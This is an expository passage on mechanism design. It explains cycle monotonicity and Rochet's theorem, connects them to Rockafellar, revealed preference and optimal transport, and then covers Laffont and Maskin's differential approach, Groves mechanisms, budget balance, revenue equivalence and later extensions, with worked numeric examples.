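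Rahman's *Detecting Profitable Deviations* (2011) gives an economic interpretation of cycle monotonicity. Suppose a population has equal numbers of types 1, 2 and 3, and everyone reports the next type, with type 3 reporting type 1. The designer receives as many reports of each type as if everyone were honest, so total payments are the same whatever the prices. But by lying, each person gets a good worth 1 more to them, so people gain 1 each on average, and at least one type gains from lying. Rahman calls a pattern of misreports undetectable if it leaves the number of reports of each type unchanged, and shows that a rule is implementable exactly when no undetectable pattern is profitable before payments.

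### Building the payments

The harder half of the theorem is that cycle monotonicity is sufficient. The proof constructs the payments. Draw a graph with a point for each type and an arrow from every type θ to every other type θ′, and label the arrow with the gain Δ(θ, θ′). Choose any type θ_0 as a base. A chain from θ_0 to θ is a finite sequence of arrows that starts at θ_0 and ends at θ, and its total is the sum of its labels. Let type θ pay the best total, or more precisely the supremum of the totals:

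$$p(\theta)=\sup\big\{\Delta(\theta_0,\theta_1)+\Delta(\theta_1,\theta_2)+\dots+\Delta(\theta_m,\theta)\big\}.$$

We first check that this number is finite. Any chain from θ_0 to θ becomes a cycle if we add the arrow from θ back to θ_0. By cycle monotonicity, the chain's total plus Δ(θ, θ_0) is at most zero, so no chain to θ has a total above −Δ(θ, θ_0). *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that without cycle monotonicity, a chain can detour to a cycle with a positive sum and go round it as many times as we like, so the totals have no upper limit.

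Next we check that nobody wants to lie. Extending any chain to θ by the arrow from θ to θ′ gives a chain to θ′, so the best total for θ′ is at least the best total for θ plus Δ(θ, θ′). That is, p(θ′) ≥ p(θ) + Δ(θ, θ′), which is the incentive constraint. This completes the proof, which uses no property of the types or outcomes. If we define the length of an arrow as its gain with the sign reversed, the best chain is the shortest path, and the condition is that no cycle has negative length. Much of the literature, including Gui and colleagues, states the theorem in this form.

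*Characterization of Revenue Equivalence* (Heydenreich, Müller and colleagues, 2007) gives an example with three types, relabelled here, that shows why single arrows are not enough.

| Type | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Good received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 2 | 4 | 3 | a |
| M | 1 | 4 | 1 | b |
| N | 2 | 5 | 3 | c |

With L as the base, a costs 0. The arrow from L to N has a gain of 1 and the chain through M has a smaller total, so c costs 1. The arrow from L to M has a gain of 2, but the chain from L through N to M has a total of 1 + 2 = 3, so b costs 3. If b cost only 2, type L would still be willing to tell the truth, but N would get 5 − 2 = 3 from b and only 3 − 1 = 2 from c. At prices of 0, 3 and 1 for a, b and c, all three types are willing to tell the truth.

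These are the lowest payments that support the allocation rule when L pays nothing. Gui and colleagues run the chains in the other direction, from each type back to the base, and get the highest such payments. In this example the two methods give the same payments, so the allocation rule determines them up to a constant, a property called revenue equivalence.

### Types on a line

In many applications a type is a single number and an outcome is a quantity, and cycles of three or more types then add nothing. The *Spence–Mirrlees condition*, also called single crossing, is that higher types always value an extra amount more: whenever θ′ > θ and x′ > x,

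$$v_{\theta'}(x')-v_{\theta'}(x)\;>\;v_\theta(x')-v_\theta(x).$$

Under this condition, f satisfies cycle monotonicity if and only if higher types never get less.

Proving one direction takes only two types. If a higher type θ′ gets less than a lower type θ and they exchange outcomes, the higher type gains more from the extra quantity than the lower type loses by giving it up. Their total value therefore rises, which violates cycle monotonicity.

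For the other direction, suppose that higher types never get less, and take any cycle. Let h be its highest type, i the type before h and j the type after it. If we drop h, so that i takes j's outcome directly, the sum changes by

$$\Delta(i,j)-\Delta(i,h)-\Delta(h,j)=\big[v_h(f(h))-v_h(f(j))\big]-\big[v_i(f(h))-v_i(f(j))\big].$$

This is zero or more, because h gets at least as much as j and values the difference at least as highly as i does. So dropping the highest type never lowers the sum. Repeating this step eventually leaves one type taking its own outcome, which gives a sum of zero. The original sum was therefore zero or less.

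This explains why the seller in the introductory auction could give the object to the highest reporter but not to the lowest. It also makes some conditions easy to check. Andraos and Ghossoub show that, for suitably ordered types, an insurer can implement contracts that differ only in their deductibles if and only if the deductible never rises with the type.

The best chains are also simple, since they climb through the types one at a time. Suppose types 1, 2 and 3 value x units at θx and receive 0, 1 and 3 units. If type 1 pays nothing, the lowest payments for types 2 and 3 are 1 and 5, and the highest are 2 and 8. Types in between would add constraints and narrow these ranges. When the types fill the whole interval, each type has only one possible payment, which the differential approach exploits.

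The types in the first three-good example cannot be ordered to satisfy single crossing. Ranking them by how much more they would pay for b than for a gives 2, 1, 3 from the top, while ranking them by how much more they would pay for c than for b gives 3, 2, 1. Reordering the goods does not help. Rochet thinks that single crossing fails in most applications, especially when people differ in more than one respect.

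### Valuations that are linear in the type

The name of the condition comes from convex analysis. Rockafellar (1966), in *Characterization of the Subdifferentials of Convex Functions*, asked when a given assignment of vectors to points consists of slopes of some convex function. A vector s is a *subgradient* of a function U at θ if, for every θ′,

$$U(\theta')\;\ge\;U(\theta)+s\cdot(\theta'-\theta).$$

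In other words, the plane through the graph at θ with slope s never rises above the graph. Where a convex function is smooth its only subgradient is the gradient, and at a kink it has many. Rockafellar's theorem is that an assignment θ ↦ y(θ) picks a subgradient of some convex function at every point if and only if, around every cycle,

$$\sum_k (\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k)\cdot y(\theta_k)\;\le\;0.$$

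If an agent's type θ lists a per-unit value for each of m goods, so that the bundle y is worth θ · y, then Rockafellar's condition is cycle monotonicity with the cycle run in the opposite direction. The convex function is the agent's utility under truth-telling, U(θ) = θ · f(θ) − p(θ). The agent picks the best item on a price list, and each item's value is linear in θ, so U is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. The incentive constraint is equivalent to U(θ′) ≥ U(θ) + f(θ) · (θ′ − θ), which means that f(θ) is a subgradient of U at θ. For a single object with a posted price of 60, U(θ) is the larger of 0 and θ − 60. Its slope is 0 below 60 and 1 above it, which is the probability that the buyer gets the object.

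Rockafellar proved his theorem by taking a supremum over chains, as in the proof above. Rochet describes his own contribution as observing that this construction works for any valuations, linear or not.

With one good, a rule is a subgradient of a convex function as long as a higher value never brings a smaller quantity. With two goods, monotonicity is no longer enough. Suppose both values lie between 0 and 1, and a seller gives the agent good 1 with probability (1 + θ_1 − θ_2)/2 and good 2 with probability (θ_1 + θ_2)/2. Every pair of types satisfies monotonicity, since if two types report each other's values, their gains sum to minus half the squared distance between them. But if eight types at the corners of the unit square and the midpoints of its sides each report the next type clockwise, their gains sum to 0.5, so no payments can support the rule.

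The trouble is that the rule's cross-effects are not symmetric. Raising θ_2 lowers the probability of getting good 1 at a rate of one half, while raising θ_1 increases the probability of getting good 2 at the same rate. If a smooth rule is the gradient of some function U, its cross-effects are equal because both are the same second derivative of U. Rockafellar described cyclic monotonicity as a discrete substitute for two classical conditions: a smooth convex function has a positive semi-definite second derivative, and the integral of a gradient around any closed loop is zero. The rule above satisfies the first condition but violates the second. *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* compares the symmetry requirement to the Slutsky equations of consumer theory, which impose equal cross-effects of prices on demand.

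The same rule shows that a long cycle can fail when all shorter ones pass. Around any polygon of types, taken clockwise, the gains sum to the enclosed area minus a quarter of the sum of the squared sides. This total is never positive for a triangle or quadrilateral, but it is for a regular pentagon. So the rule passes every test with up to four types and fails one with five. In 1966 Rockafellar thought it plausible that checking cycles of n + 1 points would always be enough in n dimensions, though he had not seriously investigated this. The rule is a counterexample in two dimensions, where cycles of three would have to be enough.

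The linear case has been useful for studying how to sell several goods. Since p(θ) = θ · f(θ) − U(θ) and f is the gradient of U almost everywhere, the seller can express revenue in terms of U and search over convex functions instead of price lists. Rochet surveys the results. With one good, the best mechanism is a posted price. With two goods whose values are independent and uniform between c and c + 1, Gregory Pavlov found that the best menu includes lotteries when c is between 0 and 0.77. The buyer can have both goods, or one good for certain and the other with some probability less than 1.

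### Two parallel problems

*Revealed preference* theory starts from a consumer's purchases at various prices and looks for a utility function that explains them. Buying a bundle when another was affordable reveals that the consumer likes the first at least as much. The *strong axiom* forbids cycles of such revealed preferences among different bundles. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a slightly weaker condition is enough when the data are finite. Some utility function explains all the purchases if no cycle includes a bundle bought when the next one in the cycle was strictly cheaper.

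In Afriat's problem the prices are known and the utilities are unknown, while in Rochet's the valuations are known and the prices are unknown. In both, the unknown numbers exist exactly when there are no cycles of a certain kind, and Rochet's 1987 paper already drew this analogy. But Rochet's test is stricter. Suppose a consumer buys one unit of a good when the price is 1 per unit, and two units when it is 2 per unit. Her purchases pass Afriat's test because two units would have cost more than she spent the first time, so she may have had a larger budget the second time. They fail Rochet's test, which assumes quasi-linear preferences, because the first purchase implies that the second unit is worth at most 1 to her, and the second purchase implies that it is worth at least 2.

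*Revealed cardinal preference* (Sákovics 2012) shows that the difference comes from requiring the marginal utility of money to be constant, which imposes a separate, stronger condition on the data. If the marginal utility of money may vary from purchase to purchase, quasi-linear preferences explain exactly the same data as ordinary preferences with a budget.

*The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (De Pascale and Pegon, 2026) compares Rockafellar's condition with its ordinal counterpart. Rockafellar's condition requires the terms around every cycle to sum to zero or less, while the ordinal condition requires only that at least one term be zero or less. For consumer data, the ordinal condition rules out cycles in which each next bundle was strictly cheaper than the one bought. De Pascale and Pegon prove that any data satisfying it, even infinite data, have a utility function under which every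 bundle strictly cheaper than the one bought is strictly worse. When an assignment satisfies Rockafellar's condition and cannot be enlarged without violating it, the associated convex function is unique up to a constant. Under the ordinal condition the function is not unique, even if functions that rank all points alike count as the same.

*Optimal transport* is the theory of how to match two populations, such as workers and firms, to maximise total surplus. Fahli and Galichon (2026), in *Optimal Transport in Economics*, explain that any optimal matching must be cyclically monotone, meaning that moving partners around a cycle cannot raise the total surplus. Under standard regularity conditions, every cyclically monotone matching is also optimal.

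To apply this to an allocation rule, imagine a population with one member of each possible type, and treat the outcomes the rule assigns as a fixed supply. With types 1, 2 and 3, the goods are worth 6 in total under the rule, but they would be worth 9 if everyone moved to the next type's good. The rule is not implementable because another way of distributing the same outcomes has a higher total value.

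An implementable rule need not be efficient. A rule that gives nothing to anyone is implementable, because there is nothing to redistribute. The population consists of the different types that a single agent might have, not the actual bidders in an auction, and the cycle condition for one agent allows no comparison with other agents.

Prices also have a counterpart in optimal transport. Every matching problem has a dual problem, which is to find a number u for each type and a price for each outcome such that

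$$u(\theta)+\text{price}(y)\;\ge\;v_\theta(y)$$

for all types and outcomes, at the least total cost. Fahli and Galichon show that the optimal matching pairs types only with outcomes for which this is an equality. If u(θ) is the utility of type θ, the inequality is the incentive constraint and the equality defines utility as valuation minus price. So the payments that support a rule are a solution to the dual problem. When types and outcomes can both be ordered and the surplus has increasing differences, it is optimal to match high with high, which is again the Spence–Mirrlees case.

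### History and limits

Rochet's 1987 paper was a ten-page methodological note. According to his retrospective, mechanism design had until then covered only one good and one dimension of private information. He was lucky to meet Rockafellar, who was visiting Paris and encouraged him to generalise the theorem. Rochet was surprised by how widely useful the condition proved, including in computer science.

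Checking every finite cycle by hand is tedious, and Rochet surveys a literature that adds structure so that fewer cycles need checking, sometimes only cycles between two types. When the number of types is finite, a computer can build the payments recursively. It starts from chains of at most one arrow, then finds the best chains of at most two arrows, and so on. The process stops because, under cycle monotonicity, going round a cycle never improves a chain.

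Rochet sees the main difficulty in choosing the best rule. A seller whose customers can walk away must leave some of them with positive utility, called *informational rent*, so that they do not pose as other types. To calculate the smallest possible rents, Rochet adds a fictitious type that gets nothing, pays nothing and has zero utility, and finds the best chain from it to each other type. For generic rules these chains form a tree. In one dimension with single crossing, the tree is always a single branch from the lowest type to the highest, so the seller knows in advance which lies to worry about.

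In several dimensions the tree depends on the rule. With types L, M and N and the same goods as before, the highest prices at which every type still participates are 1 for a, 4 for b and 2 for c. M gets no rent, N gets a rent of 1 because N could pose as M, and L gets a rent of 1 because L could pose as N. If the seller gives N good b instead of c, the highest prices become 2 for a and 4 for b. N still gets a rent of 1, but the change in N's good removes L's rent, even though L still receives a.

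Because of this dependence, the seller cannot use the standard one-dimensional method for finding the best rule, which subtracts the rents from the total surplus by a fixed formula. The seller must also consider buyers who claim to be a type that does not neighbour their own. Rochet reproduces a computed solution for a seller of a product with two attributes, where the 25 buyer types lie on a five-by-five grid. For types with high values, only the constraints towards their immediate lower neighbours bind. Towards the bottom of the grid, constraints between non-neighbouring types also bind, and whole groups of types receive the same product.

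The theorem also applies only to quasi-linear preferences, as *(Strong) Implementability with Transfer* (2024) emphasises. The painting buyer's preferences are not quasi-linear, so her payments do not enter her incentive constraints as separate terms and do not cancel around a cycle. Rochet finds optimal mechanisms much harder to characterise for such buyers, though he notes recent progress.

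## The differential approach of Laffont and Maskin

When types fill an interval, an equation for the slope of the payment can replace the incentive inequalities. Laffont and Maskin used such equations in 1980, seven years before Rochet's theorem, to study public goods. In that setting, people may try to change the outcome or what they pay by misstating how much they value the good.

### The first-order condition

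A community of n people chooses the level K of a public good, such as street lighting. Person i has a type θ_i, which is a number in an open interval, and utility v_i(K, θ_i) + t_i, where t_i = −p_i is the money that i receives. The community knows the functions v_i but not the types. A mechanism consists of a decision rule d(θ), which gives the level for each list θ of reported types, and a transfer t_i(θ) for each person. Laffont and Maskin assume that all these functions are continuously differentiable.

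Fix the other people's reports. If i's true type is θ_i and i reports r, i's utility is

$$v_i\big(d(r,\theta_{-i}),\theta_i\big)+t_i(r,\theta_{-i}).$$

Strategy-proofness requires that r = θ_i maximise this expression, so its derivative with respect to r must be zero there. This gives

$$\frac{\partial t_i}{\partial\theta_i}(\theta)=-\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial K}\big(d(\theta),\theta_i\big)\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial\theta_i}(\theta).$$

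If a slightly higher report would bring i extra lighting worth 5 cents, i's transfer must fall by 5 cents. If it fell by less, i would exaggerate, and if it fell by more, i would understate.

Any number in the interval might be i's true type, so the equation holds at every θ_i. It therefore gives the slope of i's transfer, and integrating it gives the transfer up to a constant. The constant may depend on the others' reports, so it is a function h_i(θ_{-i}).

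### Groves mechanisms

A level of lighting is efficient if it maximises the sum of everyone's valuations. At that level the marginal valuations add up to zero, so minus i's marginal valuation equals the sum of everyone else's. If we substitute this into the first-order condition, the right side becomes the rate at which i's report changes the others' total valuation. Integrating gives

$$t_i(\theta)=\sum_{j\neq i}v_j\big(d(\theta),\theta_j\big)+h_i(\theta_{-i}).$$

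Mechanisms with an efficient decision and transfers of this form are called *Groves mechanisms*, after Theodore Groves, who introduced them in 1973. Person i receives what the decision is worth to everyone else, plus a term that i cannot influence. Person i's utility is therefore the community's total valuation plus that term. An honest report leads to the level that maximises this total, so i has no reason to lie.

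That argument shows that Groves mechanisms are strategy-proof. Laffont and Maskin's Theorem 3.1 adds that, in their model, no other smooth efficient mechanism is. Jerry Green and Laffont had already proved this for domains that contain every continuous valuation. Theorem 3.1 shows that a single interval of types is enough, even though ruling out most valuations leaves fewer lies to deter and could have given the designer more freedom in setting transfers.

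Suppose three neighbours choose how many hours of street lighting to have, and a neighbour of type θ values K hours at θK − K²/2, which is highest at K = θ. The efficient level is the average of the three types. A higher report raises the average by a third of the increase, and a neighbour's marginal valuation at the average is θ_i minus the average. So the slope of the transfer is −(θ_i − average)/3, and integration gives

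$$t_i=-\frac{\theta_i^2}{9}+\frac{\theta_i S_i}{9}+h_i,$$

where S_i is the sum of the other two reports.

Let the types be 3, 6 and 9, so that the efficient level is 6. Without transfers, the neighbour who wants 9 hours would report 18 and get 9. With transfers, a report of 12 raises the level to 7, which is worth 2.5 more to this neighbour, but the transfer falls by 4, because the other two neighbours' combined valuation falls from 18 to 14. In this example, misreporting by e always lowers the misreporting neighbour's payoff by e²/6.

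The first-order condition also applies when the decision is not efficient. If the street gave the third neighbour double weight, the level would be (θ_1 + θ_2 + 2θ_3)/4, and the same integration would give that neighbour a transfer of −θ_3²/8 + θ_3(θ_1 + θ_2)/8 + h_3. In a 1982 paper, Laffont and Maskin characterised the transfers for a broad family of decision rules that includes the efficient one.

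### Balanced budgets

The equations are most useful when the designer wants other properties besides honest reporting, such as balance. A mechanism is *balanced* if its transfers always add up to zero, so the community neither needs outside money nor has to throw any away. Groves mechanisms are not balanced in general, and the designer can only try to balance them by adjusting the functions h_i.

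Suppose the transfers do add up to zero for all reports, and differentiate the sum once with respect to every person's type. Each h_i disappears because it does not depend on θ_i. The first-order condition replaces the slope of each t_i, which leaves

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial^{\,n-1}}{\partial\theta_{-i}}\left[\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial K}\big(d(\theta),\theta_i\big)\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial\theta_i}(\theta)\right]=0,$$

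where the operator in front of the bracket differentiates once with respect to each other person's type. Theorem 4.1 in the 1980 paper is that, for sufficiently smooth valuations, a balanced and efficient strategy-proof mechanism exists if and only if this equation holds for some efficient decision rule. Sufficiency follows by integrating back. The designer can therefore check whether balance is possible from the valuations and the decision rule, without looking for the transfers.

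For the three neighbours, the bracket is (θ_i − average)/3. Differentiating it with respect to both other types gives zero, so balance is possible. One solution is

$$h_i=\frac{\theta_j^2+\theta_k^2}{18}-\frac{2\theta_j\theta_k}{9},$$

where j and k are the other two neighbours. With types 3, 6 and 9, the neighbours at the extremes each pay 1.5 and the one in the middle receives 3.

With only two neighbours and the same valuations, balance is impossible because the transfers add up to θ_1θ_2/2 plus terms that each depend on only one type. But h_1 can depend only on θ_2 and h_2 only on θ_1, so neither can cancel the product. With three neighbours, the third person's h can cancel the product of the other two types.

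Laffont and Maskin prove the two-person impossibility for every family of valuations that meets a richness assumption. The assumption requires that each person's report always affects the level and that the second derivatives of the valuations do not sum to zero at the chosen level. Some such assumption is necessary because, if everybody is known to have the same favourite level, the community can choose it without transfers.

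With valuations K − θK², no efficient, strategy-proof and smooth mechanism balances the budget, however many people there are. In 1980 Laffont and Maskin conjectured that the quadratic family θK − K²/2 was the only nontrivial one that permits balance.

### Coalitions

Strategy-proofness only rules out gains from one person misreporting alone. In their section on coalitions, Laffont and Maskin ask when a mechanism also prevents groups from raising their members' total utility by misreporting together. An efficient mechanism prevents this for the group of all n people exactly when the transfers add up to a constant, so for this group the requirement amounts to budget balance.

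Smaller groups are harder to deter from misreporting. In the balanced mechanism for the three neighbours, suppose those of types 6 and 9 each overstate their type by 3. The level rises from 6 to 8, and their combined valuation rises from 54 to 56. The third neighbour now pays these two 5.5 instead of 1.5, so together they gain 6.

No choice of transfers would help. If i and j cannot gain together, a small change in j's report must leave the sum of their utilities unchanged. Person j's first-order condition already makes the effect on j's utility zero, so the effect on i's utility must be zero too, and i's transfer has to change with j's report at the rate −(∂v_i/∂K)(∂d/∂θ_j). For the neighbours, the slopes of t_i with respect to θ_i and θ_j are therefore both −(θ_i − average)/3. By Young's theorem, the order of differentiation does not matter for a smooth function, so the derivative of the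 first slope with respect to θ_j must equal the derivative of the second with respect to θ_i. But the former is 1/9 and the latter is −2/9, so no function t_i has these slopes.

A set of slopes is *integrable* if some function has them. Laffont and Maskin prove that the slopes required by a single pair are never integrable under their richness assumption. They prove the same for any two coalitions that differ by exactly one member. However, a mechanism for four people with quadratic valuations can deter misreporting by every individual and by one particular group of three.

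### What the first-order condition leaves out

A first-order condition concerns only very small lies, and it can hold at a minimum as well as at a maximum. Suppose a buyer whose type θ lies between 0 and 1 values x units at θx, and a seller gives 1 − θ units to type θ. The first-order condition has a solution in which type θ receives a payment of θ²/2. Truth-telling satisfies the condition but is the worst possible report. For example, a buyer of type 0.5 gets a utility of 0.375 from reporting honestly and 0.5 from reporting either 0 or 1.

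For efficient decisions this problem does not arise, because under a Groves mechanism each person maximises the community's total. For other rules the designer needs a further condition. If a buyer of type θ reports r, the first-order condition for type r lets us write the derivative of the buyer's utility as

$$\left[\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial x}\big(f(r)\big)-\frac{\partial v_r}{\partial x}\big(f(r)\big)\right]f'(r).$$

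Under the Spence–Mirrlees condition, the bracket is positive when r is below θ and negative when r is above it. So if f never falls, utility rises until the report reaches the truth and declines after that, and even a large lie cannot give more utility than the truth. This is the differential form of the discrete result that higher types must never get less.

The other two restrictions are more serious. In an auction that gives an object to the highest bidder, a bidder's allocation jumps from 0 to 1, and so does a decision to build a bridge or not. Many types also cannot be summarised by one number. Later work has relaxed both restrictions considerably.

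### Uniqueness of payments on larger domains

The result for efficient mechanisms does not require one-dimensional types. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, proved that only Groves mechanisms are efficient and strategy-proof whenever the domain is *smoothly connected*. This means that any valuation in an agent's domain can be changed differentiably into any other without leaving the domain, with valuations changing at a bounded rate along the way. All convex domains are smoothly connected, including the set of all concave valuations. Laffont and Maskin note that his theorem is more general than theirs, but that his proof, unlike theirs, does not construct the transfers.

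The argument shows why payments are unique. Suppose a mechanism pays person i the Groves transfer plus an extra amount e(r) that depends on i's report r. Under the Groves transfer alone, a small lie costs i very little. Misreporting by 3 cost the neighbour 1.5, but misreporting by 0.3 costs only 0.015. If e had a positive or negative slope, the gain from a small lie in the right direction would be roughly proportional to the lie, and for a small enough lie it would exceed the loss. So e must be constant. (Holmström has to show first that e is regular enough to have a slope at almost every point.)

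The argument fails if the loss is proportional to the lie, which happens when valuations have a kink at the chosen decision. In Holmström's two-agent example, agent 1's valuation of each decision is not differentiable at just one type. A mechanism can then add a payment that depends on agent 1's own report and still keep truth-telling optimal. Holmström nonetheless concluded that restricting preferences would not usually give a designer any new mechanisms, and regarded this as bad news because Groves transfers rarely balance.

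For decisions that are not efficient, the corresponding result comes from the *envelope formula*. Return to a single agent with a type on a line, an allocation rule f and a payment p, and let U(θ) = v_θ(f(θ)) − p(θ) be the utility from telling the truth. A small rise in θ changes U directly, because the new type values the same outcome differently, and indirectly, because the agent now makes a different report. By the first-order condition, the indirect effect is zero. Only the direct effect remains, so

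$$U(\theta)=U(\theta_0)+\int_{\theta_0}^{\theta}\frac{\partial v_s(x)}{\partial s}\Big|_{x=f(s)}\,ds.$$

The derivation above assumes that f is smooth, but the formula also holds for rules that jump, as long as valuations change smoothly enough with the type. Suppose an auctioneer gives an object to the highest bidder, a bidder values it at θ, and the highest rival report is 60. The derivative of the bidder's valuation with respect to θ is 1 if the bidder wins and 0 otherwise. So a bidder of type 100 must be exactly 40 better off than one who loses, and if losers pay nothing, the winner pays 60. To keep the auction strategy-proof, the auctioneer can choose only an amount to charge or pay the bidder that does not depend on the bidder's own report.

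This is revenue equivalence, which the three-type example with prices 0, 3 and 1 also satisfies. Heydenreich and colleagues characterise it without derivatives, for any set of outcomes, using the graph of incentive constraints. If θ pays nothing, chains from θ to θ′ give the lowest payment for θ′, and chains back to θ give the highest. An implementable rule therefore determines payments up to a constant exactly when these two payments are equal for every pair of types, which means that the best totals in the two directions add up to zero.

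Suppose that bidders in the auction can only have whole-number types. Type 60 would gain 60 before payments by posing as type 61, and type 61 would lose 61 by posing as type 60. These add up to −1, so the price can be anything from 60 to 61. If types are multiples of 0.1, the sum is −0.1 and the price lies between 60 and 60.1. When every number is a possible type, only one price is possible. A domain with no gaps between types can thus produce revenue equivalence even though the allocation rule jumps.

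The one-parameter result is standard in algorithmic game theory, where it is called Myerson's Lemma. But Apt and Heering argued that the uniqueness of payments was not well established in that literature. They gave an elementary proof and showed that the general case follows from a little-known result about real functions.

### Several parameters

Now return to types θ = (θ_1, …, θ_m) that list per-unit values for m goods, and let f be a smooth allocation rule. There is now one first-order condition for each component of the report:

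$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta_k}=\sum_{j}\theta_j\,\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial\theta_k}.$$

These are m slopes for a single function p, so they have to be integrable. If we differentiate the k-th slope with respect to θ_l and the l-th with respect to θ_k, the terms containing second derivatives of f are the same and cancel. What remains is

$$\frac{\partial f_l}{\partial\theta_k}=\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial\theta_l}.$$

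The matrix of derivatives of f must therefore be symmetric, which again means that the cross-effects are equal. With one parameter, f has only one derivative, so the condition holds automatically and is easy to miss if one starts from the one-dimensional theory.

If the matrix is symmetric, some payments satisfy the first-order conditions, but truth-telling might still minimise the agent's utility. To rule this out, the matrix must also be positive semi-definite. This means that if the type moves a little in any direction z, the change in the bundle must be worth zero or more at the values z. With a single good, the quantity must never fall as its value rises. For smooth rules on a convex set of types, symmetry and positive semi-definiteness together are equivalent to cycle monotonicity. The rule that fails on a cycle of five types has a matrix that is positive semi-definite but not symmetric.

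For linear valuations, the envelope formula implies that the utility U changes along any path of types by the integral of f(θ) · dθ. If the path returns to its start, U must return to its original value, so the integral is zero. Cycle monotonicity gives the same conclusion, because a cycle with many closely spaced types approximates a loop. The sum around the cycle must be zero or less in both directions, and reversing the direction reverses the sign of the integral, so the integral must be zero.

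### The three types with lotteries

The three-type example in which no prices work for the goods a, b and c has a continuous version. Let the possible types be all mixtures of the original three. A type with weights (w_1, w_2, w_3), which are non-negative and add up to 1, has the corresponding average of the original valuations:

$$\big(2w_1+3w_3,\;\;3w_1+2w_2,\;\;3w_2+2w_3\big).$$

The rule gives this type good a with probability w_1, b with probability w_2 and c with probability w_3, and the agent values a lottery at its expected value. The original types 1, 2 and 3 are the corners of a triangle and still receive a, b and c for certain.

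This rule is weakly monotone, so checking pairs of types reveals no problem. If any two types exchange their lotteries, their total value falls by half the squared distance between their weights.

Along the side from type 1 to type 2, the values of a, b and c change by −2, −1 and 3. A type that is a fraction s of the way along gets a with probability 1 − s, b with probability s, and never c. By the envelope formula, the agent's utility changes at the rate −2(1 − s) − s = s − 2. Over the whole side this adds up to −1.5, so type 2 must be 1.5 worse off than type 1. By the same calculation, type 3 must be 1.5 worse off than type 2, and type 1 must be 1.5 worse off than type 3. Type 1 would then have to be 4.5 worse off than itself, so no payments can support the rule.

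The cycle condition measures the same failure. With only the three corners in the cycle, the gains from reporting the next type sum to 3. Adding the midpoints of the sides raises the sum to 3.75, and it approaches 4.5 as the types along the sides become denser.

### Local conditions without smoothness

Rules for selling or allocating goods often have jumps, where the matrix of derivatives does not exist. Archer and Kleinberg, in *Characterizing truthful mechanisms with convex type spaces*, replace both requirements on the matrix with conditions that are defined for any allocation rule. They wanted conditions that were easier to work with than Rochet's, because at the time they knew of only one case in algorithmic mechanism design where someone had designed a mechanism by enforcing his inequalities directly.

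*Local weak monotonicity* replaces positive semi-definiteness. It requires every type to have a neighbourhood in which it satisfies weak monotonicity with every other type. *Vortex-freeness* replaces symmetry. It requires that, for every type and every plane through it, the integral of the rule is zero around all sufficiently small triangles in that plane with a corner at that type. If the set of types is convex, a rule is implementable if and only if it satisfies both conditions. The set of types may be infinite-dimensional, such as the set of all increasing functions from quantities to values.

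To prove that the conditions are sufficient, Archer and Kleinberg take any cycle of types and join them by straight lines, which stay in the domain because it is convex. They use weak monotonicity to show that the sum of the gains around the cycle is at most minus the integral around this polygon. In the lottery example, the sum is 3 and the bound is 4.5. They then cut the polygon into triangles small enough for vortex-freeness to apply to each. The integrals along shared edges cancel, so the integral around the polygon is zero and the sum of the gains is zero or less, as Rochet's theorem requires.

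Because triangles are two-dimensional, a rule on a convex domain of any dimension is implementable if it is implementable on every two-dimensional slice. Archer and Kleinberg comment that truthfulness is more complicated in two dimensions than in one, but not significantly more complicated in infinitely many than in two.

They also show how to assemble rules from pieces. Computer programs with if-then branches typically divide the types into regions and follow a simple rule in each. If the rule in each region is locally implementable, and some regularity conditions hold, the designer needs to check only local weak monotonicity at the boundaries. This removes much of the restriction to smooth rules, but it keeps the assumption of quasi-linear preferences.

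### Valuations with kinks

The envelope formula and its relatives still need valuations that vary smoothly enough with the type. Carbajal and Ely (2013), in *Mechanism design without revenue equivalence*, study what happens when valuations don't. In their opening example, both types and quantities lie between 0 and 1. A buyer of type θ values x units at θx when x ≤ θ, and at 2θ² − θx when x > θ. The buyer's value therefore rises up to θ units and falls after that, so the efficient rule gives type θ exactly θ units.

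A seller can implement this rule by giving the units away, which leaves type θ with a utility of θ², or by charging θ²/2, which leaves type θ with θ²/2. Both mechanisms are strategy-proof, use the same allocation rule and give type 0 nothing, but they raise different revenue. Revenue equivalence fails because each type receives the quantity at which its valuation has a kink. When the units are free, a buyer who misreports by a small amount e loses θe. Because this loss is proportional to e, the payment can vary somewhat without making misreporting profitable.

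In this situation the derivative in the envelope formula does not exist. For a fixed quantity x, the valuation rises with the type at the rate 3x just below θ = x and at the rate x just above it. Carbajal and Ely replace the derivative with any integrable function s(θ) that stays between the two one-sided rates, here between θ and 3θ. They then require that, for all types θ̂ < θ,

$$v_\theta(f(\theta))-v_{\hat\theta}(f(\theta))\;\ge\;\int_{\hat\theta}^{\theta}s(z)\,dz\;\ge\;v_\theta(f(\hat\theta))-v_{\hat\theta}(f(\hat\theta)).$$

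They call this condition integral monotonicity. Under some regularity assumptions, a rule is implementable with utility U if and only if some such s satisfies the condition and U is the integral of s plus a constant. When types have several dimensions, the integral of s around any closed path must also be zero, as in the smooth case.

The choice s(θ) = 2θ makes the units free, s(θ) = θ gives the charge of θ²/2, and anything in between also works. But s(θ) = 3θ does not work, although it stays within the one-sided rates. With this choice, the seller pays the buyer θ²/2, and a buyer of type 0.4 gets 0.24 from reporting truthfully but 0.42 from reporting 1.

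The allocation rule limits payments but no longer determines them. If two mechanisms use the same rule and give the lowest type the same utility, type θ's utility differs between them by at most the integral of the gap between the one-sided rates. In the example, this bound is θ², and the utilities differ by θ²/2.

Kinks can sometimes help a designer. Carbajal and Ely consider two residents of a square city who choose the site of a public facility, with travel costs proportional to the distance in each direction. Any site whose coordinates lie between theirs is efficient. No Groves mechanism for this problem has payments that are always zero. But if the city picks an extreme site, such as the one with the lower of the two reported coordinates in each direction, both residents report honestly without any payments. This is a phantom-voter rule applied to each coordinate. It is efficient and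 balances the budget with two people, which Laffont and Maskin showed to be impossible for smooth mechanisms in their richer families.

Loss aversion can produce such kinks. If a buyer minds a shortfall from an expected quantity more than they value an equal surplus, their valuation has a kink at that quantity. Carbajal and Ely find that a seller's best mechanism gives a whole range of such buyers exactly the quantity they expect, so we cannot dismiss the failure of revenue equivalence as rare.

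### Derivatives without quasi-linear utility

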